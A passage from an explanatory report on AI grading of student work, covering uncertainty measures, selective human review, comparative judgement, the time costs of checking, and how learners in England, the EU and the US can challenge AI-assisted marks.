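The reviewer spends time on the "Get help" answer, for which either mark is defensible. Nobody reviews the third answer, whose writer fails because the grader penalises non-native phrasing on every run. Raising the agreement threshold to 100% wouldn't help, because the runs already all agree on that answer's mark.

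If a person checks only the answers on which a model's repeat runs disagree, they can miss most of its errors. Claude Sonnet 4 was almost perfectly consistent in the Berlin study, yet 41% of its scores with a basic prompt didn't match the experts'. Such a check would have covered almost none of those scores. Korthals and colleagues also found that wrong marks were often repeated in nearly all of a single model's runs. Combining different models exposed more of these errors, but it can't expose the ones that all the models share.

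A better measure of uncertainty might do more. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, compared 14 measures using 14 models and 14 questions, with five gradings of each answer. The best on average was entropy, which depends on how the marks are spread:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of runs that gave mark *i*. Marks of 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 give an entropy of 0.67, while 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1 give 0.95, because the last two marks also differ from each other. The share of runs that gave the most common mark is 60% in both cases, so it doesn't capture this difference. Five identical marks give an entropy of zero, whether they are right or wrong.

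No measure was best in every case, and the rankings varied most between questions. On two public datasets, comparing the written reasons worked better than counting marks for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest grader, but counting marks worked better for the weakest. That makes some sense, since a model that always gives the same mark may still give different reasons for it. But the written reasons may not have produced the mark, and a grader could repeat the same bad reason every time.

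### Selective review in New Zealand

New Zealand already uses selective review in a national writing test. Software marks every script, and experienced markers then mark about 30% of them without seeing the software's marks. *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026) describes three groups of scripts that get this second marking: about 5,500 that the system flags as low-confidence or a safety concern, up to 1,000 with very low or very high marks, and about 10,000 near the cut score.

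Checking answers near the cut score makes sense because small errors there can change a result. But an occasional gross error can change a result at any score. The Massachusetts essay that got 0 instead of 6 could have been far from any cut score, so course staff also need to check unusually low marks.

In the first round of 2026, 84.5% of the software's totals were within one point of the human mark on a 16-point scale, and its totals were 0.3 points lower on average. Dong and Darr warn that these scripts were chosen because they were harder or more important, so the figures don't show how accurate the software was overall. Nobody measured its errors on the other 70% of scripts, roughly 38,500.

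They recommend adding a random sample of 500 to 1,000. If a share *p* of the scripts have a serious error, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If 1% of scripts had a serious error, a random sample of 500 would almost certainly include one. At the Massachusetts rate of one in 536, the chance of including one would be 61% with 500 scripts and 85% with 1,000. Checking a sample helps estimate how common serious errors are, but it doesn't correct the scripts outside the sample. However, finding one serious error can lead the exam body to search for others like it.

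Dong and Darr also suggest marking fewer scripts near the cut score, or having people review the software's marks there instead of marking blind. The second idea calls for caution because the software tends to be slightly harsh, and teachers in the Greek experiment were more likely to leave a harsh mark in place when they thought it came from an AI. A reviewer's mistake near the cut score is also more likely to change the result.

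### Using AI to check human marks

In AI checking, a person's mark stands unless the AI's is very different, in which case another person reads the answer. A person still has to read every answer, but AI checking can replace routine second marking, and it fits Ofqual's rule against using AI as the sole marker. It can also catch human mistakes. In earlier work on the same programming course, Korthals and colleagues found that human markers sometimes overlooked rubric criteria or syntax errors.

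The AI will miss a human error if it makes the same one. It may also raise many false alarms if its marks span a narrower range than human marks. In the psychology study, work with a human mark of 75 would typically get about 64 from the AI, so a rule that flagged every gap above ten points would flag much of the best work, even if the human marks were right.

A fairer test compares the AI's mark with the one it usually gives to work with that human mark:

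$$\text{unexpected gap} = A - \bigl[c + b\,(H - c)\bigr]$$

With the figures from that study, *c* is about 60 and *b* is 0.27. If the human gives 75 and the AI gives 63, the unexpected gap is about −1 and nobody needs to intervene. If the AI gives 50, the gap is about −14, and a second reader should mark the essay without seeing either earlier mark.

There is little direct evidence that AI checking makes human marks fairer. In a trial registered in 2026, *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali plan to test whether AI guidance reduces teachers' grading errors and the effect of students' names on marks.

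### Choosing the better of two scripts

Comparative judgement is another way to combine people and AI. The judge, human or AI, reads two scripts and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns thousands of these choices into a scale. In a common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that script *i* beats script *j* depends on the difference between their positions on the scale, θ<sub>i</sub> and θ<sub>j</sub>:

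$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i - \theta_j}}{1 + e^{\theta_i - \theta_j}}$$

If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the model spaces the three evenly and predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time. Judges don't have to agree on what a mark of 14 means, so a generally harsh judge doesn't skew the results.

No More Marking, a British company that sells comparative judgement to schools, first had LLMs give each script a mark. Its *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that the models made baffling errors and often disagreed with the human consensus, but did much better when they compared scripts. In a 2025 trial reported by Schools Week, the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human choices. Human judges had agreed with each other 87% of the time in an earlier assessment. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because agreement is easier when the scripts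 in a pair are very different.

By February 2026, No More Marking had used its AI system on nearly half a million pieces of writing by students aged 5 to 16. Its post *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) says the company has not yet found a major disagreement in which it thinks the AI judged wrongly. The post promotes the product, and the company itself decided who was right, so this is weaker evidence than a blind review by outsiders would be.

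The company acknowledges that when the AI transcribes a handwritten script, it sometimes improves the writing, and the student then gets credit for the improvements. A school that uses the system said it would limit AI to half of the judgements for young writers. Its teachers had also seen so little of the students' work that they found it hard to follow the year group's progress.

People usually make 10% of the judgements, which No More Marking says is enough for a human to see every script twice. Full human judging would therefore mean about 20 views per script. The 90% saving is measured against those 20 views, so a teacher who would have marked each essay once may save much less. Two human views can reveal a script that is badly out of place, but they can't determine its exact position near a grade boundary.

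An AI grader can also agree with human markers often while relying on a bad shortcut, such as the length of an answer. Daisy Christodoulou of No More Marking, quoted in Eedi's *AI in Education #1*, would prefer a model that ignored length and had 80% agreement to one that relied on length and had 95%, because students would soon learn to exploit the second. Reading the scripts on which people and AI disagree is a better way to find such a shortcut than looking at the agreement rate.

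### What a check costs

The argument against human checking is that it saves little time if the checker reads every answer in full, and a quicker check gives little protection against errors. Suppose a department has 100 essays to mark. Marking an essay without AI takes 15 minutes, reading it and checking the AI's mark takes 12, and glancing at the AI's mark and comments takes two.

| Arrangement | Human time |
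|---|---|
| Two people mark every essay | 50 hours |
| A person and the AI mark every essay, and a second person marks 10 disputed ones | 27.5 hours |
| One person marks every essay | 25 hours |
| A person reads every essay and checks the AI's mark | 20 hours |
| The AI marks every essay, and a person marks 30 of them blind | 7.5 hours |
| A person glances at every AI mark | 3.3 hours |

A careful, full review saves only a fifth of one marker's time. A two-minute glance saves 87%, but a 2,000-word essay takes about eight minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so the reviewer would be judging the AI's comments rather than the student's work. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds* (2026) reports on a trial in UK universities and colleges supported by Jisc, an education technology body. The initial results suggest that AI marking with human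 oversight may not save academics any time in the long run.

Parallel and selective marking can both save time while keeping some human review. With parallel marking, a department that already has two people mark every essay could replace one of them with a calibrated AI grader and save 22.5 hours, and a person would still read every essay. A department with only one marker would spend 2.5 hours more than it does now. Selective review would save that department 17.5 hours but leave 70 essays unread by a person. Marking a random five of those would take someone 1.25 hours. One small sample would reveal only common errors, but samples from several courses or years could show how often the AI is wrong when its confidence is high.

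## What do the rules require, and can a learner challenge an AI mark?

Learners can usually challenge an AI-assisted mark in some way, but few have a clear right to all the records that would show whether it was wrong. England's exams regulator doesn't let AI be the sole marker in the qualifications it regulates, and EU law classes most AI grading in education as high-risk. These rules mainly put duties on colleges, employers and software companies.

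Suppose Lena is the trainee whose answer to the tank question began "Not go inside." She is still learning English. She deserves three marks and a pass, but the AI grader gives her two marks because of her phrasing. An assessor signs off the score, and she fails. She wants to know whether software chose the score, why she lost a mark and who can change the result.

### England: a person has to mark

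If Lena's course leads to a regulated qualification in England, AI can't be its only marker. Ofqual told awarding organisations this in September 2023. Ofqual (2024) later explained in a policy paper that its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and that AI marks could be biased, inaccurate or hard to explain. The policy doesn't count software as AI if it only applies fixed marking rules set by experts.

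The ban also affects appeals. According to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, only a person can count as an assessor under Ofqual's rules, whether for giving marks or reviewing them. An awarding organisation therefore couldn't settle Lena's complaint just by running her answer through another model. The rule also covers work that colleges mark themselves.

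The rules are less clear about how much the person has to do. Lena's assessor may have read her answer carefully or spent ten seconds on it. In Ofqual's January 2026 working paper, Williamson asks which kinds of monitoring should count as meaningful human oversight. For example, experts might monitor the statistics for each question without reading individual answers. Williamson does not settle this, but argues that any process that uses AI must specify what the human does and who is accountable for the final mark.

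If Lena's complaint succeeded, the awarding organisation would have another problem, because other learners probably lost marks for similar phrasing. Having people re-mark everyone's work would be expensive. Williamson notes that if they re-marked only the affected answers, they would in practice judge them by slightly different criteria from the rest. And if nobody could explain the error, it would be hard to tell which answers it had affected.

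Williamson's main objection to relying on AI marks is a lack of evidence. Good results on one exam don't show that a grader will work on another with different questions and candidates. Williamson cites Schneider and colleagues, who recommended in 2023 that users check an AI grader on every new exam, but accepted that the human marking this requires would greatly reduce the benefit of using one. Collecting evidence is more worthwhile for tests that repeatedly assess the same skill, such as English language tests. Williamson doesn't rule out using AI marks in high-stakes exams in future, and supports using AI now to check human marking and train markers.

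On 16 July 2026, in response to a request from three government ministers, Ofqual published an updated policy that puts more emphasis on innovation and growth and commits Ofqual to proportionate regulation. But Ofqual stated in its announcement, reposted in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, that its regulatory approach "remains the same". RM's *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* suggests that some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow. RM has a commercial interest in the question because it is adding AI marking to its exam platform.

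Students who doubt a GCSE or A-level mark can ask for a review, usually through their school. The reviewer corrects marking errors but doesn't mark the script afresh, so a mark stands if an examiner could reasonably have given it. This works if an examiner used judgement to decide the original mark. In *Ofqual boss*, Ofqual's chief regulator, Bauckham (2026), warned that when AI generates marks, it becomes much harder to explain how the AI reached them or what rights students have to challenge them.

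### Academic judgement at universities

Universities in England set their own rules for marking degree work. A student who has completed a university's appeals process can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), but the Higher Education Act 2004 stops the OIA from reviewing academic judgement. The OIA defines this as judgement on a matter where "the opinion of an academic expert is essential". It normally covers decisions about marks, degree classes and whether feedback is correct or adequate. The OIA can still examine the facts of a case and whether the process was fair.

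In Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), Jim Dickinson argues that AI marking could weaken this protection. A judgement qualifies only if an expert has looked at the work and formed a view. The OIA can investigate whether that happened, because it is a question of fact. If a lecturer signed off an AI mark without reading the essay, the university might not be able to defend the mark as academic judgement.

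A 2013 High Court case gives this argument some support. According to New Law Journal's *University—Conferring of degrees—Plagiarism* (2013), the judge held that most, but not all, plagiarism allegations involve academic judgement. The OIA must therefore examine what kind of judgement a case involved.

The argument is strongest when nobody has read the work, and much weaker when a lecturer has read the whole essay alongside the AI's mark. The Greek experiment in the previous section suggests that the AI's mark might sway the lecturer, but the lecturer would still have formed a view. Second markers often see the first marker's mark too, and universities treat the second markers' decisions as academic judgement.

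Even if Dickinson is right, the OIA wouldn't choose a new mark itself. It could recommend that the university get an academic to mark the work properly, and the new mark might not be higher.

OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes a complaint from an MBA student who suspected that AI had written feedback on a dissertation. The student found the comments too generic to be useful, and an AI detection tool had indicated that AI wrote part of them. The student asked for more detailed feedback and for the provider to reconsider the work. The provider replied that it hadn't used AI, and that its markers followed a standard marking scheme and a set template.

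The OIA found the complaint not justified. Wonkhe reports that the OIA thought it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account of how they marked the work than to the detection tool. That seems fair, since a template could also make comments look generic. But the case doesn't test Dickinson's argument, because the provider denied using AI. It also shows how little a student can prove without records. A log of what software the marker used, and when they opened the dissertation, would have been much better evidence than a detection tool's estimate.

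### The EU AI Act

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. One entry covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes in educational and vocational training institutions at all levels, including when the results steer what someone learns next. An employer's own course may fall outside this entry, because the employer isn't normally a training institution. But another entry covers AI that employers use to evaluate workers' performance or to decide on promotion, dismissal or terms of work. If Lena's employer used her mark to decide whether to promote her, the grader would probably be high-risk.

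The Act exempts some systems that don't pose a significant risk, including those that only look for departures from a person's usual decisions and don't replace the human assessment. A system that checks human marks might qualify, but one that proposes the mark probably wouldn't, because it influences the result. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people.

Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Article 14 specifically mentions automation bias as something that overseers must be able to watch for. A college that uses such a system must:

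- give oversight to trained people with the authority to act;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
- tell learners that it uses the system in decisions about them.

Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before they start using one.

A college that writes its own grading prompt for a general chatbot may take on the supplier's duties as well as its own. This can happen under Article 25 when an organisation changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The supplier's duties include preparing technical documentation, which a lecturer who pastes a rubric into a chatbot is unlikely to have done.

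Under Article 86, Lena could ask the college for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main reasons for the decision. She could do so only if the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect on her and she considered that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not give her a right to a new mark.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for Annex III uses, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Colleges and employers should check the current consolidated text of the Act before relying on either date.

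South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, has a comparable rule. It counts student assessment in preschool, primary and secondary education as "high-impact". Organisations that provide AI systems for this purpose must arrange human oversight and explain the results and main criteria as far as is technically possible.

### When a signature is enough

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies regardless of the AI Act's timetable. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Failing a qualification that Lena needs for her job would probably count, but a low mark on a practice quiz wouldn't. An organisation can make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or Lena explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, she can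 ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

Lena's mark may still fall under Article 22 even if an assessor signs it off. European data protection authorities advise that human involvement must be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An assessor who compares Lena's answer with the rubric and is free to overrule the AI should meet this standard, but one who approves 200 marks in an hour without opening the answers should not.

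In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, a college that nearly always adopts the AI's mark might not avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a staff member sign off on the mark.

UK law now uses a similar test. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Act made it easier for organisations to take such decisions when they don't use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, but people can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

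This can leave Lena with fewer rights after a careful check than after a careless one. If the assessor reads her answer properly and still gives it two marks, Article 22 doesn't entitle her to another opinion. If the assessor just clicks "approve", Article 22 may entitle her to one, but she first has to find out that this happened.

### The United States

American law has no close equivalent to the EU's rules on AI grading, so a learner's options depend on who set the test. For state school tests, they often depend on the state's own procedures. In Texas, for example, districts can request rescores. A state's contract with a testing company can set accuracy targets and penalties, but students aren't parties to it and normally can't enforce it.

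The federal student privacy law, FERPA, lets parents and adult students inspect education records and ask for corrections. They could ask to fix a 3 that was recorded as a 2, but they can't use the correction process to dispute whether the answer deserved a 3.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. A grader that penalises non-native phrasing could disadvantage people of some national origins. But since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, *Alexander v. Sandoval*, individuals can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination, which would be hard to prove against a school that simply bought a poor grader. Employment law also allows claims over unintentional discrimination, and pass rates such as those compared under the four-fifths rule can be evidence.

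American judges also defer to academic decisions. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), the Supreme Court said that judges shouldn't override such a decision unless it departs so far from academic norms that those responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment". This test resembles Dickinson's argument about marks that no expert decided.

Public employees may have another way to challenge a secret scoring system. Teachers in Houston sued their school district over performance scores from a company's statistical model, which they couldn't check because the company kept its methods secret. In 2017 a federal judge let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial, and the two sides then settled. The case suggests that a public employer takes a legal risk if it threatens someone's job over a score that nobody outside the company can verify.

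Some states have added rules for employers. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline or selection for training. It also bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on a protected group. California requires employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. Colorado passed a wider law in 2024 that also covers education, but legislators later postponed it, so it may not apply yet.

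### What Lena would need for an appeal

To show that her mark was wrong, Lena would need several records and a new opinion.

| What she needs | What it would show | How far the rules help |
|---|---|---|
| Her answer and any comments on it | Which points she made | The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that exam answers and examiners' comments are personal data, so candidates can ask for a copy. UK data law exempts the answers themselves, though exam boards have their own arrangements. |
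| The rubric | What should have earned a mark | Exam boards often publish mark schemes. Employers usually don't have to. |
| The full prompt | Whether the grader's instructions matched the rubric | The rules on explanation may require the main reasons, but not clearly the prompt itself. |
| The model version and settings | Whether anyone can repeat the grading | High-risk systems in the EU must keep logs, but the learner has no general right to see them. |
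| A fresh human mark | Whether an expert thinks she should pass | A right to human intervention doesn't guarantee that the person marks without seeing the AI's mark. |

A reviewer who had the prompt and the model version could correct Lena's grammar, keep her three points and have the same model grade both versions several times. Regrading only her original answer would probably give two marks every time, without showing why. If only the corrected version got three marks, her grammar would be the likely cause. The reviewer could then search for other learners who had lost marks in the same way.

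This test works only while the original model is available, and providers withdraw old versions, as Sunkavalli found during the essay audit. So the college should also save the model's full output and any change the assessor made. These text files cost very little to keep. Six months of logs may not be enough, because the doctors' exam error took 17 months to come to light.

A course provider could reasonably object to giving learners the prompt, because it may contain sample answers that the course wants to reuse, and learners could tailor their answers to it. An independent reviewer could instead inspect the prompt and tell Lena whether it matched the rubric.

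The fresh mark matters most, because it can correct Lena's result even if nobody works out what went wrong. The second marker should see her answer and the rubric but not the earlier mark, and preferably shouldn't know she has appealed. A human marker might also penalise her phrasing, so the instructions should state that only the content counts.

### Do strict rules protect learners?

A fault in a widely used AI grader can affect thousands of learners at once, which is one argument for strict rules. Replacing examiners would also have drawbacks that accuracy figures don't measure. Williamson points out that many examiners are teachers who take what they learn from marking back to their classrooms. If AI replaced them, fewer people would be able to spot its mistakes or take over if it broke down. A grader trained on one year's marks could also judge later students' work by outdated standards.

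Public trust is another reason for caution. Williamson recalls how strongly people reacted when England changed its exam arrangements, including by using an algorithm, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Bauckham argues that even a technically perfect marking system fails if people don't understand it or don't know who is responsible for mistakes.

But Williamson accepts that researchers can't fully explain how human examiners reach their marks either, and the lecturers in Bloxham's think-aloud study often used the criteria to justify a mark they had already chosen. Human-marked essays would also struggle to meet a requirement that marking be fully explainable. The practical difference is that an appeal body can question a human examiner about a decision, although the answer may also be a justification after the fact.

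e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* makes the case for moving faster. Exam boards already use double marking and statistical checks because human markers get tired and drift in their standards, so the association thinks the right question is whether AI can make the whole process more accurate and fair. It describes one project with over 91% agreement with benchmark marks across tens of thousands of answers, in which people reviewed the low-confidence ones. The association doesn't name the project or the mark scale. On one-mark questions 91% might be ordinary, while on long essays it would be remarkable. Its members include technology companies, so it isn't a neutral judge.

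A rule that blocks or delays a better AI grader also harms learners, because it leaves them with more wrong marks, even if those marks come from people. Williamson notes that AI could make exams cheaper, return results sooner and remove some of the random error in human marking. But checking an AI grader properly costs money, and Williamson cites a warning from Casabianca and colleagues that this could make an off-the-shelf model less cost-effective than expected.

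A ban on AI as the sole marker ensures that a person is involved, but not that the mark is right. It would arguably allow a tired assessor to agree with every AI suggestion, yet it would forbid a thoroughly tested system from marking alone even if that system made fewer mistakes. Regulators could instead require a random sample of work to be re-marked blind, whether a person or AI marked it first, and publish how often the result changes. They would then have to decide how many wrong results to tolerate from human markers as well as from AI.
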